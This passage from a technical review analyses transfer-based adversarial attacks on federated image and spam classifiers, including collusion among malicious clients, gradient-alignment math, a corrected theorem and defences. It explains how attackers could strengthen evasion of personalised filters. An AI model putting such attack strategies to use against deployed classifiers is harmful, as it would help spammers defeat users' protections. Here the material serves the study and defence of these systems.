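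Later methods try to use the same models more effectively. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out that simply merging the models' outputs ignores differences in how much their gradients vary, so the attack can get stuck at an input that works only against the ensemble. The Common Weakness attack, from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), addresses this by favouring inputs around which the loss is flat and towards which the models' gradients agree. The same paper compares adding surrogates to adding training data, because an attack crafted on few models overfits to them, much as a model trained on few examples does.

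Computation usually limits the size of an ensemble, because every model adds a gradient to each step. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) got 8.5% higher transfer with the same amount of computation by using a changing set of four models from a pool of twenty. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) goes from four surrogates to six and eight, and mixes convolutional networks with vision transformers, which process images quite differently.

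The surrogates in these studies usually have different architectures and similar training data, whereas federated clients normally have the same architecture and different data. The diversity that makes ensembles strong may therefore be smaller among clients. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* considers ensemble attacks impractical because several surrogates are hard to obtain. Yang and colleagues disagree, since anyone can download many pre-trained models. Surrogates are harder to obtain for a model trained on private mail, but a personalised federated system removes this difficulty by giving the attacker a separate model for every account they control.

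### Why attacks transfer

A short calculation explains why a second or third model can help. For a small change $\delta$, the victim's loss $L_v$ rises by roughly

$$L_v(x+\delta) - L_v(x) \approx g_v \cdot \delta, \qquad g_v = \nabla_x L_v(x)$$

An attacker who has the victim's model and an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ does best to spend the whole budget in the direction of $g_v$, which raises the loss by $\varepsilon \lVert g_v \rVert$. An attacker with a surrogate follows the surrogate's gradient $g_s$ instead. The change is then $\delta = \varepsilon\, g_s / \lVert g_s \rVert$, and the victim's loss rises by about

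$$\varepsilon\, \lVert g_v \rVert \cos(g_s, g_v)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It equals the fraction of the white-box gain that a transferred perturbation achieves, so a perturbation computed on a surrogate with a cosine of 0.3 achieves 30% of the gain of one computed on the victim's own model.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) identifies both factors, the size of the victim's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's, and adds a third, the variance of the surrogate's loss. If that loss is very irregular, the attack tends to end at a peak that exists only in the surrogate. Simpler models have smoother losses and often make better surrogates. The experiments covered handwritten digits, faces and Android malware. Detecting malware is fairly similar to detecting spam.

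In simulations with local models, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found that adversarial examples transferred better when the victim model's gradient was larger, regardless of the attack, architecture or training method used to produce them.

Liu and colleagues found average cosines of only 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of separately trained networks, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. However, two random directions in a space with as many dimensions as a photograph of the usual $224 \times 224$ pixels typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so the gradients are more aligned than chance would explain. The low cosines are also consistent with how much the attacks had to change the images. Changes of one or two brightness levels always fooled the network on which they were crafted, but left the other networks with at least 84% accuracy. Changes of about 23 levels were needed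 to reduce the other networks' accuracy to between 5% and 39%.

The calculation is a first-order approximation that treats the loss as linear, but PGD takes several steps and the gradient changes along the way. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) measured the gradients of tens of pairs of models during an attack and found that the gradients in a pair may drift further apart after some initial steps. The cosine at the original input can therefore overstate how well a long attack transfers. Kim and colleagues' version of PGD also uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so its direction differs slightly from the one in the formula.

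### What pooling adds

Suppose that $n$ colluders scale their gradients to length 1 and average them. Each gradient has cosine $a$ with the victim's gradient and cosine $b$ with every other colluder's. The average still has a product of $a$ with the victim's direction, but it is shorter than 1, because the parts on which the colluders disagree cancel out. Its squared length is

$$\frac{n + n(n-1)\,b}{n^2} = \frac{1 + (n-1)\,b}{n}$$

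Dividing $a$ by the length gives the cosine between the average and the victim's gradient:

$$a\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,b}}$$

For example, if $a = 0.3$, $b = 0.1$ and $n = 3$, the cosine rises from 0.3 to 0.47, so three clients would achieve about 58% more than one with the same budget. FedAvg gives every client the same model, so $b$ and the square root are both 1 and pooling adds nothing.

This illustration favours the attackers because each colluder resembles the victim more than it resembles its partners. If the victim is just another client, $a$ and $b$ should be about equal. With both at 0.3, three clients reach only 0.41, and adding more can't take them past $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55. Each client's gradient then has a part that all clients share and a part of its own. Averaging removes the colluders' own parts but can't reproduce the victim's.

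Kim and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate for real clients. Their gradient measure is 0 for FedAvg, 0.78 for FedEM, 0.85 for pFedDef and 1.31 for local training. If these values are angles in radians, as they appear to be, and if the colluders differ from one another as much as they differ from the victim, the formula gives the following cosines.

| Training method | One client | Three clients pooled |
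|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FedEM | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| pFedDef | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Local training | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Pooling perturbations would give the largest relative gain where the clients share least. The expected gains for FedEM and pFedDef are modest and similar, at 11% and 14%. If only gradient direction mattered, an ensemble attack should work about equally well on both.

### The test on FedEM and pFedDef

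On CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues gave each of three attackers a model equal to one of the three component models, as if each attacker's data came entirely from one distribution. The attackers computed perturbations for the same input and sent the average to the victim. Attacks on FedEM succeeded more often as more clients took part, but extra clients did not help against pFedDef. Kim and colleagues attribute this to pFedDef's adversarial training of every component model, which defends the whole set.

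The first-order formula suggests a more specific reason. Adversarial training limits how much a model's loss rises within the budget, usually by making the gradient $\lVert g_v \rVert$ smaller. Even a perfectly aimed perturbation then has a weaker effect, so the attacker gains little from better aim. Comparing gradient sizes in the two systems would test this explanation.

The colluders in pFedDef also use adversarially trained surrogates, and attacks built on these might transfer poorly. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no consistent effect of this kind. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and measured how well nine attacks transferred from surrogates of different robustness. The correlations between surrogate robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and the paper concludes that a surrogate's robustness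 isn't a significant factor. A correlation of 0.5 is not negligible, so surrogate robustness might still matter for a particular attack. But the finding makes it more likely that pFedDef's resistance comes from the victims' models than from any defect in the attackers' models.

Plain averaging is a weak ensemble attack because it shortens the perturbation. In the illustration with $b = 0.1$, the average of three full-length perturbations has only 63% of their length. The pooling formula assumes that the attackers rescale the average to the full budget. If Kim and colleagues used the average without rescaling it, as their description suggests, the first-order gain in the victim's loss is no greater than the mean gain of the three separate attacks.

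Averaging can still raise the success rate, because it spreads the effect more evenly across victims. Suppose there are three equal groups of victims, each relying mainly on a different component, and an attack succeeds if it raises a victim's loss by at least 4 units. A perturbation crafted on one component raises the loss by 9 for the group that relies mainly on it and by 3 for the other two, so it succeeds against a third of the victims. The average of three such perturbations, one per component, raises every victim's loss by $(9+3+3)/3 = 5$ and succeeds against all of them. If adversarial training halves every effect, the average raises the loss by only 2.5 and fails against every victim, while a single perturbation raises its own group's loss by 4.5 and still succeeds against that third.

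These invented numbers reproduce the experiment's pattern without assuming that pFedDef has any special resistance to collusion. They also illustrate how much the result may depend on the budget and the method. A joint optimisation against all three components would be a harder test, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the difference could be large. Until someone runs that test, the experiment supports only the claim that pFedDef withstands averaged perturbations from up to three clients on CIFAR-10. Kim and colleagues write that the defence holds even with "many participating adversaries", which is too broad a claim because they tested no more than three.

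The comparison between one client and three is also uneven because three attackers use more computation. If each runs the usual ten steps of PGD, three attackers compute thirty gradients and a lone attacker computes ten. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, confirms that combining surrogates improves transfer, but cautions that many recent attacks are stronger because they use extra computation, and recommends that researchers report how much they use. A lone attacker running thirty steps would be the natural control. When Kim and colleagues separately tested longer attacks, extra steps hurt FedEM more than pFedDef, as extra clients did.

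### One FedEM client already holds all the components

A more basic problem is that the attack in this experiment does not require collusion. FedEM sends every component model to every client, so one malicious client can compute all three perturbations on its own machine and average them.

The ordinary single-client attack on FedEM is already an ensemble attack. A FedEM client mixes the probabilities of its components in the proportions $\pi_{c,m}$, using the same formula that Liu and colleagues use to mix the probabilities of their surrogates with the weights $\alpha_i$. A spammer who attacks her own personalised filter is therefore attacking an ensemble of three models, with weights that suit her own mail.

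More clients don't widen her choice of directions either. The loss of client $c$ on an input with correct label $y$ is $-\log h_c(x)_y$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L_c = -\frac{1}{h_c(x)_y} \sum_{m} \pi_{c,m}\, \nabla_x h_m(x)_y$$

At any input, this is a weighted sum of the three components' gradients. Forty colluding clients would produce forty different sums of the same three vectors, and one client can compute all three vectors alone. The pooling formula still applies to the average of the forty sums, but a single client could reach the same direction by changing the weights.

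Compromising real users' devices could help the spammer guess the victim's proportions a little better, because she would see which mixtures are common. She could then choose weights that suit a typical victim instead of weighting the components equally. Fake accounts would not help her in this way, because she sets their mixtures herself.

The FedEM result therefore bears more on the single-client baseline than on collusion. One well-informed client can push FedEM's accuracy below the 13% measured in the single-client tests, because the client in those tests attacks only its own mixture. The same reasoning is mildly reassuring for pFedDef, because if averaging over all the components did not strengthen the attack, the 48% accuracy against a single client is probably not just a result of that client using the wrong weights.

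### Where extra identities would reveal more

Collusion should help attackers more in personalised systems, where each client sees only part of what the system learns. One common design shares most of a network's layers and leaves a few private to each user. An attacker with one account has the shared layers and one set of private layers. Each further account adds another set, which is not redundant because no client holds a complete shared model. The three-client test would measure real collusion in such a system.

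Collusion is less promising when clients tune a shared model locally. Averaging would cancel their individual adjustments, but the result would probably be close to the shared model, which a malicious client already has from the last round of training. Extra accounts would then add less than the pooling formula implies, unless tuning moved all the clients away from the shared model in a similar direction.

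Clustered systems sort clients into groups and train one model per group. *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (Werner, 2023) analyses one such scheme, in which a thresholding rule groups clients with similar objectives. If the server sends each client only its own group's model, the attacker does not need to combine models, because one account in the victim's group gives her the victim's exact model. Extra identities raise her chance of landing in that group. With five groups of equal size and accounts placed at random, one account matches a given victim 20% of the time, three do so 49% of the time ($1 - 0.8^3$) and ten 89% of the time. If the server instead sends every group's model to all clients so that they can choose the best fit, one account is enough, as in FedEM.

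Colluding clients gain the most from combining their perturbations when training is purely local, because each client knows only its own model. By the estimate above, pooling three local models would raise the cosine by about 40%, though from a low starting point. But these models are so inaccurate that few people would want to use them.

In all these systems, the identities must also produce different models. When fake accounts all train on the same invented mail, $b$ is close to 1, so by the formula fifty of them are worth about as much as one.

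## Colluding clients pooling their training data

Colluding FedAvg clients gain nothing from combining their models, which are identical, but pooling their training data can help if the system hides the shared model and they have to train a surrogate. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) measured how much the extra data helps. The November 2024 revision is titled *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*.

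### Attackers who cannot see the model

The malicious clients train honestly until the server has finished the model. They then pool their data, train a surrogate on it, run PGD on the surrogate and attack the finished model with the resulting inputs. In the spam example, twenty mail users would merge their labelled mail, train a filter on it and test their advertisements on that filter.

FedAvg sends the model to every client it selects, so the assumption that clients can't see the model needs justification. Li, Gao and Wang concede that participants ideally have access to the shared model, but argue that providers of real systems encrypt or encapsulate the training. For example, people help train Gboard by installing an app. To get the model, an attacker would have to break into the app or intercept and decrypt its traffic. Li, Gao and Wang consider this much harder than behaving honestly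 and keeping one's own data.

The weakness of this argument is that a single attacker needs to break in only once. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* assumes that malicious clients can inspect everything the server sends them, including the current model, in each round they join. In an experiment reported in an appendix, Li, Gao and Wang saved copies of the shared model during training, which took about 75 epochs, and ran PGD on them. Attacks crafted on the copy from epoch 20 worked on the finished model 90% of the time, and those from epoch 60 worked 95% of the time. A single client who can read one early copy therefore does about as well as twenty clients who pool their data.

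The assumption fits better where training happens on the server. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) describes a prototype in which devices upload encrypted data and the server does the training. According to *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), trusted execution environments on the server can compute the gradients, and the operator can load a proprietary model into them. A client in such a system has its own data but never receives the model during training. If the finished model also stays on the server, pooling data is one of the few options the attackers have left. They have no local model to use as the surrogate, unlike the attacker studied by Xiong and colleagues, who uses his own.

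### Transfer rate and transfer accuracy

Li, Gao and Wang measure success in two ways, both based on four sets of test inputs:

- $s_1$: inputs that the surrogate classifies correctly
- $s_2$: inputs whose attacked version the surrogate misclassifies
- $s_3$: inputs that the target classifies correctly
- $s_4$: inputs whose attacked version the target misclassifies

The attacked versions always come from the surrogate. With $N$ test inputs in total, the two measures are

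$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{|s_1 \cap s_2 \cap s_3 \cap s_4|}{|s_1 \cap s_2 \cap s_3|}, \qquad \text{transfer accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|s_4|}{N}$$

The transfer rate measures how often an attack that fools the surrogate also fools the target, counting only inputs that both models classify correctly without the attack. Transfer accuracy is the target's adversarial accuracy over all inputs, including those it gets wrong without any attack. A successful attack produces a high transfer rate and a low transfer accuracy.

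Transfer rate and transfer accuracy can give quite different impressions of the same attack. Suppose a weak surrogate classifies 300 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and PGD fools it on all 300. The target classifies 900 of the 1,000 correctly, including 280 of those 300, and the attack fools it on 210 of the 280. The transfer rate is $210/280 = 75\%$, which suggests a strong attack. But the attack hardly works on the 700 photographs that the surrogate misclassified. The target gets 100 of these wrong after the attack, but it already got 80 of them wrong before. It also still misclassifies the other 20 of the first 300. That makes $210 + 20 + 100 = 330$ errors, so the transfer accuracy is 67%, only 23 points below the target's clean accuracy.

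With an accurate surrogate, the two measures agree, because the transfer accuracy is roughly the clean accuracy times one minus the transfer rate. They can disagree when the surrogate is weak, as it is for small groups of colluders. The photographs that a weak surrogate classifies correctly may be unusually easy ones, on which the target is hard to fool. The transfer rates for one colluder and for twenty are therefore measured on different sets of photographs, which may explain part of the difference between the rates.

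### How success grows with the number of colluders

The main experiment divides CIFAR-10 into 100 equal i.i.d. parts, which gives each client 500 images. Li, Gao and Wang train two kinds of network, a ResNet50 and a small convolutional network (CNN). They stop federated training when the ResNet50 reaches 90% clean accuracy and the CNN reaches 75%. The colluders know which kind of network the target is and train their surrogate centrally, on one pooled data set. They then run ten steps of PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 of 255 brightness levels.

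The table gives the transfer rates for ResNet50. The last column is for surrogates that start from a network pre-trained on ImageNet and also train on automatically altered copies of the photographs (data augmentation).

| Colluders out of 100 | Pooled photographs | Plain surrogate | With pre-training and augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.5% | 36% |
| 2 | 1,000 | about 3% | 48% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 58% | over 80% |
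| 20 | 10,000 | about 90% | – |
| 30 | 15,000 | 84% | – |
| 100 | 50,000 | 69–72% | – |

(The paper gives 71.94% in the main text and 68.94% in an appendix for what appears to be the same test with everyone's data.)

A plain surrogate trained on data from one or two clients is almost useless. Each additional colluder raises the attack success rate by about 7 percentage points between two and ten colluders, and by about 3 points between ten and twenty. The CNN is harder to attack. Twenty colluders reach a success rate of about 50% against it, compared with 56.59% for a central surrogate trained on all the data.

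Smaller federations need fewer colluders, and the reason becomes clear once the pooled photographs are counted:

| Clients in total | Colluders | Pooled photographs | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5,000 | over 60% |
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | over 70% |
| 100 | 10 | 5,000 | 58% |
| 10 | 2 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 30 | 5 | about 8,300 | 90% |
| 100 | 20 | 10,000 | about 90% |

One client with 5,000 photographs is about as effective as ten colluding clients with 500 each. Collusion helps here because it gives the attacker more data, and the number of identities hardly matters in itself.

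The experiment can't show whether success depends on the amount of data the colluders pool or on its share of the total, because the total is always 50,000 photographs. In a real system with a million equal clients, attackers who need a fifth of all the data would have to control about 200,000 clients, far more than the 1% that poisoning researchers consider feasible to compromise. If they need about 10,000 examples however large the system is, a few heavy users might be enough. Testing a fixed group of colluders in a growing federation would settle this.

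### Two meanings of 3%

The abstract of the revised paper reports an attack rate above 80% with only 3% of the clients' data. This result uses AutoAttack, a set of several different attacks, which achieves a transfer rate above 80% with three of the 100 clients. Plain surrogates from one or two clients had only 3% success with PGD. A method designed for networks like ResNet50, which have shortcut connections between layers, needs ten clients to exceed 80%.

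The figures for AutoAttack are not entirely consistent. The introduction of the 2023 version gives 81% for five clients and 85% for seven, apparently with augmented surrogates, while the results section gives over 80% for three and 85% for ten. The abstract therefore describes the most favourable combination of attack and network that Li, Gao and Wang tried, on data they divided evenly and at random.

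In these tests, attackers with better methods also gain less from colluding. A lone client who downloads a pre-trained network and augments its data reaches 36%, compared with 58% for ten clients with plain surrogates. With AutoAttack, going from three colluders to ten adds at most five points.

Li, Gao and Wang argue that taking part in the training also matters, because a surrogate trained on the target's actual training data transfers better than one trained on fresh data of the same kind. A surrogate trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, did poorly. An outsider who collects similar photographs is therefore at a disadvantage, but probably not a decisive one if she can collect many more of them.

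### Why success peaks and then falls

Surprisingly, a surrogate trained on 20 clients' data beats one trained on all clients' data. Li, Gao and Wang suggest that the surrogate differs from the target in two ways. A surrogate trained on little data is inaccurate and puts the boundaries between classes in the wrong places. More data corrects this until the surrogate is about as accurate as the target. After that, the most important difference is that the colluders train centrally, while the target is an average of many clients' models.

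To check this, the colluders trained the surrogate in federated fashion, dividing the pooled data into simulated clients on their own machines. This helped only slightly with a few colluders, but the transfer rate no longer fell as more joined. It kept rising and finally reached 99%. By then the attackers had nearly all the data, so a small group can't expect the same rate.

The colluders don't need to know how the target's data were originally divided. Over four repetitions, surrogates trained with the original division and with a new random one performed about equally well ($p = 0.393$). This is unsurprising for i.i.d. data, since random divisions are statistically equivalent. The result may not hold when clients' data differ in distribution.

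The federated surrogate is good evidence that the training method matters. But this explains a plateau better than a fall, because a constant difference between central and federated training would stop the rate from rising without lowering it. For the rate to drop from 90% to about 70%, the difference has to grow as the surrogate gets more data. Training a central surrogate on more data may strengthen weaknesses that the federated model doesn't share. Comparing the surrogates' gradients with the target's at 20 and at 100 clients would test this directly.

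An alternative to pooling data is to query the hidden model and train a surrogate on its answers. In the comparison by Li, Gao and Wang, querying worked slightly better than the plain pooled surrogate, but matching one client's data took 500 queries, and matching twenty clients' data would take 10,000, which a provider might notice or charge for. The federated surrogate did better than querying throughout, and colluders could combine the two methods if the provider allows some queries.

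### Averaging more clients per round as a defence

The provider can choose how many clients to include in each round. Li, Gao and Wang varied this number from 1 to 100 and attacked each finished model with two centrally trained surrogates, one using all the data and the other using the data of 30 clients. The transfer rate fell as the number of clients rose, with a Spearman correlation between −0.71 and −0.83 for both networks and both surrogates. A correlation of −1 would mean that every increase in the number of clients lowered the transfer rate. They conclude that defenders can benefit from averaging over more clients.

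These correlations show that the effect is fairly consistent, but say nothing about its size. The theory behind it is also looser than it seems. It uses the standard decomposition of the expected squared error of an average of $n$ independently trained models on attacked inputs:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{n}$$

The bias is the error the models share, and the variance measures how much they differ because of their training data. Averaging reduces only the variance. The formula applies to averaging the predictions of independent models, whereas FedAvg averages weights and sends the result back to the clients every round, so their models are far from independent. Averaging more clients would not remove a weakness they all share, and attacks transfer because of shared weaknesses.

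The trend also appeared with Krum and with two other rules that limit outlying updates. In its original form, Krum selects the one update closest to its neighbours instead of averaging. If Li, Gao and Wang used that form, something other than averaging must explain at least part of the effect, perhaps that a larger group contains a more typical update.

The main problem with averaging more clients as a defence is that it was tested only against central surrogates. Colluders who know that the server averages many clients can simulate this averaging on their own data, and the 99% for federated surrogates suggests that doing so would recover much of what they lost. Averaging more clients also does nothing against an attacker who has extracted the model.

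Averaging more clients per round also requires more communication. A system with millions of phones may already average more than 100 clients per round, and the tests don't show whether averaging even more would help. Including more clients is reasonable where it adds little overhead and also improves training, but a provider shouldn't rely on it for security.

### Are federated models more robust than central ones?

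Li, Gao and Wang report that federated models withstand attacks better than centrally trained ones when both have the same clean accuracy. They matched the accuracies by stopping the training of both kinds of model early. The results for adversarially trained ResNet50 models, where the attacker has the target's own weights, show that matching the accuracies matters a great deal.

| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained ResNet50 | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
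|---|---|---|
| Central, stopped early | 81% | 23% |
| Federated, stopped early | 80% | 36% |
| Central, full training | 89% | 46% |
| Federated, full training | 81% | 39% |

At equal accuracy, the federated model is 13 points more robust, but with full training the central model is both more accurate and more robust. A developer who could choose either would have little reason to stop central training early just to match the federated model's accuracy, so central training is the better practical choice for this network. Without adversarial training, neither ResNet50 is robust: at equal accuracy, the federated model's robustness is 0.05% and the central model's is 0.01%.

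The evidence is better on ImageNet200, a larger set of photographs that the revised paper adds, where the federated model's advantage doesn't depend on stopping the central model early. After full adversarial training, the two models have almost the same clean accuracy (55% for the federated model and 56% for the central one), but the federated model has 41% adversarial accuracy, compared with 33% for the central one.

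Li, Gao and Wang trained the federated models with a learning rate of 0.1 and no momentum, and the central models with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. Such settings can affect robustness on their own. Training a central model with the federated settings would help separate their effect from that of federation.

For transferred attacks, the result depends on the surrogate. At equal accuracy, attacks built on a central surrogate fool the federated ResNet50 72% of the time and another central model 91% of the time, which supports the claim. Attacks built on a federated surrogate succeed more often against the federated model (99.8%) than against the central one (97.7%). The same is true for the small CNN, at 76% against the federated model and 72% against the central one. For both architectures, the federated surrogate is more effective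 against either target, so an attacker who chooses it will find the federated model slightly easier to fool.

The paper's theoretical argument doesn't remove this difficulty. It gives a lower bound on the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, and this bound is lower when the target is federated, but that doesn't prove that the actual cosine is lower. The derivation also assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, unlike the losses of the networks in the experiments.

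## Data similarity between attacker and victim

Pooling data helps colluders because their surrogate model then resembles the target more closely. Xiong and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples transfer best between clients with similar data. If so, an adversary should care about whose devices it controls as well as how many. However, they test only a single attacker, and their main theorem contains two errors.

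### The FedProx setting

The clients train with FedProx, a variant of FedAvg from Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, in which each client $k$ minimises its own loss $F_k$ plus a penalty for moving away from the shared model $w^t$ it received:

$$\min_{w}\ F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert w - w^t \rVert^2$$

The server accepts unfinished work from slow devices and averages the results into one shared model, as in FedAvg.

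Xiong and colleagues call FedProx a personalised method, but it gives every client the same final model. The clients' models differ only while they train between two averaging steps, or if each client keeps its last local version. A victim who uses the shared model is as exposed as under FedAvg. The theorem is therefore about models that start from the same weights and then train separately, much as in local tuning.

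### From class proportions to losses

Xiong and colleagues measure transfer by how much the loss on an adversarial example $x'$ differs between the attacker's model $w_A$ and the victim's model $w_V$. A small gap means strong transfer, because an example that greatly raises the attacker's loss must then raise the victim's loss too. They first assume that the loss changes by at most $\iota$ per unit of change in the weights:

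$$\left| L(w_A, x', y) - L(w_V, x', y) \right| \le \iota\, \lVert w_A - w_V \rVert$$

They then bound the distance between the two clients' weights. This distance is zero at the start of the round, and each training step of size $\eta$ can increase it in two ways. The step multiplies the existing distance by at most $b = 1 - \eta\mu + \eta\gamma$, where $\gamma$ bounds how fast the gradient changes with the weights. It also adds to the distance because the clients have different proportions $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ of each class $c$, which moves their weights in different directions.

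### Two errors in the printed theorem

In the paper's derivation, the new difference is proportional to

$$\left\lVert \sum_{c} p_V(c) - p_A(c) \right\rVert$$

This formula adds up the class differences before taking the norm. Since each client's proportions add up to 1, the result is zero for any two clients. For example, if half of the spammer's mail is spam but only a fifth of the victim's is, the differences are −0.3 for spam and +0.3 for other mail, which cancel. All clients would therefore finish the round with identical weights, whatever their data.

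The second error hides the first. The derivation multiplies the class difference by a sum of gradient terms, but the theorem adds the two. Because the class difference is zero, it drops out of the sum, and the remaining bound doesn't depend on the clients' data.

Both errors can be corrected. The first seems to come from a simplified notation that uses the same symbol for the gradient of every class. If the gradients really were the same, different class proportions would have no effect and zero would be the right answer. With a separate gradient for each class, the absolute values belong inside the sum, as in a nearly identical argument by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*. Restoring the product as well gives

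$$\left| L(w_A, x', y) - L(w_V, x', y) \right| \le \iota\,\eta\; d \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}\, G_l, \qquad d = \sum_{c} \left| p_V(c) - p_A(c) \right|$$

Here $m$ is the number of local training steps, and $G_l$ is the size of the largest class gradient of the attacker's model, where $l$ counts back from the last step. The distance $d$ is 0 for clients with the same class proportions and 2 for clients with no class in common. For the spammer and her victim, it is 0.6.

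Zhao and colleagues used their version to compare a federated model with a centrally trained one, and they also measured how much the two models' weights differed. After one round, the difference was larger in every layer when the clients' class proportions were further from the overall proportions. This held for all three of their datasets and supports the step from differences in data to differences in weights, although for a different pair of models.

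### What the corrected bound supports

The corrected bound supports the claim that clients with similar class proportions have similar models after brief local training, and that an adversarial example therefore has a similar effect on those models. It also suggests a drawback of FedProx. A larger penalty $\mu$ lowers $b$ and keeps the models closer together, which should make attacks transfer more easily.

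The bound only limits how large the gap can be, so it doesn't show that attacks transfer poorly between clients with different data. It is also likely to be very loose. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\gamma - \mu = 10$, for example, $b$ is 1.1, and the powers of $b$ over 100 steps add up to about 138,000.

Class proportions are also a crude description of data. The argument assumes that each class looks the same at every client. If a dentist and a student both get 30% spam, the distance between them is zero, so according to the bound their filters are identical, even if their messages have little in common.

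A small gap doesn't guarantee a successful attack. A filter with two labels misclassifies a message when its loss exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If a doctored advertisement has a loss of 0.75 on the spammer's filter and 0.65 on the victim's, the gap is only 0.10, but the attack fails. If the victim's loss rises to 5 while the spammer's stays at 0.75, the attack easily succeeds, although the gap of 4.25 counts as poor transfer. The bound guarantees success only if the attacker's loss exceeds the bound by more than $\ln 2$, or by more than $\ln C$ with $C$ classes.

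### Tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Xiong and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They divided the data among 10 or 100 clients, either evenly at random or with class proportions that varied between clients. They trained two networks, VGG11 and the larger WideResNet-28-10, and used four attacks with 100 steps and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 out of 255 brightness levels.

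The attack success rate fell sharply as the distance between the attacker's and victim's weights increased. The distance between class proportions, this time with the absolute values inside the sum, was positively correlated with the loss gap. The Spearman correlation was above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other, with p-values close to zero. These moderate correlations leave most of the variation in the gap unexplained. The p-values may overstate the certainty, because the same client can appear in many pairs, which makes those pairs dependent.

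Undefended FedProx kept less than 1% accuracy against every attack, even with non-i.i.d. data. This is hard to reconcile with the falling success rate, because the distance between two clients can make little difference if nearly every attack succeeds. The two results probably come from different test conditions, which Xiong and colleagues don't explain. The low accuracy would be expected if FedProx keeps the clients' models almost identical, and it resembles the 0% that Kim and colleagues found for FedAvg.

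### A learned mask on singular values

The proposed defence adds a filter in front of the model and combines it with adversarial training. The filter adapts a module from Liu et al. (2025), in *Defending Against Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks Using SVD-Driven Feature Evolution*. Singular value decomposition splits an image into simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. The filter multiplies these strengths by a learned mask $M$ and puts the image back together:

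$$x = U \Sigma V^T \quad\longrightarrow\quad U(\Sigma \odot M)V^T$$

A mask of 1, 0.9 and 0.2 would change an image's strengths from 10, 3 and 0.5 to 10, 2.7 and 0.1. The mask is meant to weaken the patterns that attacks exploit and keep those the model needs. Each client learns the mask together with the model's weights, and gives clean and adversarial examples equal importance.

The table compares the defence with FAT. The ranges cover the four attacks, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

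| Data | Network | FAT, adversarial accuracy | Gain in adversarial accuracy | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, i.i.d. | VGG11 | 78–84% | 1.2–1.9 | −0.9 |
| CIFAR-10, i.i.d. | WideResNet | 78–81% | 2.0–4.3 | +0.4 |
| SVHN, i.i.d. | VGG11 | 43–54% | 2.5–7.4 | 0.0 |
| SVHN, i.i.d. | WideResNet | 55–60% | 1.6–3.5 | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, non-i.i.d. | VGG11 | 45–49% | 4.6–5.1 | −2.6 |
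| CIFAR-10, non-i.i.d. | WideResNet | 46–48% | 8.4–9.3 | +3.0 |
| SVHN, non-i.i.d. | VGG11 | 27–33% | 1.1–3.4 | +0.5 |
| SVHN, non-i.i.d. | WideResNet | 23–26% | 1.4–3.1 | +1.3 |

The defence beats FAT in every comparison and usually reduces clean accuracy only slightly. The consistency is encouraging, but the results don't show how much performance varies between training runs, so the gains of one or two points are uncertain.

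The 78–84% figures for FAT on i.i.d. CIFAR-10 look more like protection against an outsider than against an insider. With the same budget, Li, Gao and Wang measured only 39% for an adversarially trained federated model when the attacker had its weights, and Kim and colleagues also found FAT much weaker against insiders than against outsiders. Xiong and colleagues have the attacker use a "local surrogate model", but don't specify whether it is adversarially trained or includes the mask. If it lacks these defences, the results don't show how well the system withstands one of its own clients, who would have both.

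### Does uneven data protect the clients?

Uneven data made undefended models harder to attack in most of the experiments in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*. Li, Gao and Wang used a centrally trained surrogate to attack federated models and varied how unevenly the target's training data were divided among clients. Limiting the number of classes per client lowered the transfer rate for both ResNet50 and a small CNN. The rank correlations between the maximum number of classes and the transfer rate were 0.76 to 0.80 for ResNet50 and 0.45 to 0.67 for the CNN. When they drew the class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which allows any degree of unevenness, the effect was clear for ResNet50 (0.59, $p = 0.006$) but absent for the CNN (0.07, $p = 0.76$).

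These tests don't compare an attacker's data with a victim's, because the surrogate uses everyone's data and the target is one shared model. Kim and colleagues come closer to this comparison, since one client attacks another. In their experiments, a more uneven data split made FedEM and FAT more robust but pFedDef less robust.

Xiong and colleagues' results with adversarial training also show less robustness on uneven data, although they don't discuss this. On CIFAR-10, FAT's adversarial accuracy fell from 78–84% on i.i.d. data to 45–49% on uneven data. On SVHN, it fell from 43–60% to 23–33%, while clean accuracy fell by only two to five points, so less accurate models can't be the main reason. The comparison is imperfect because clients trained for three local epochs per round on uneven data and only one on i.i.d. data.

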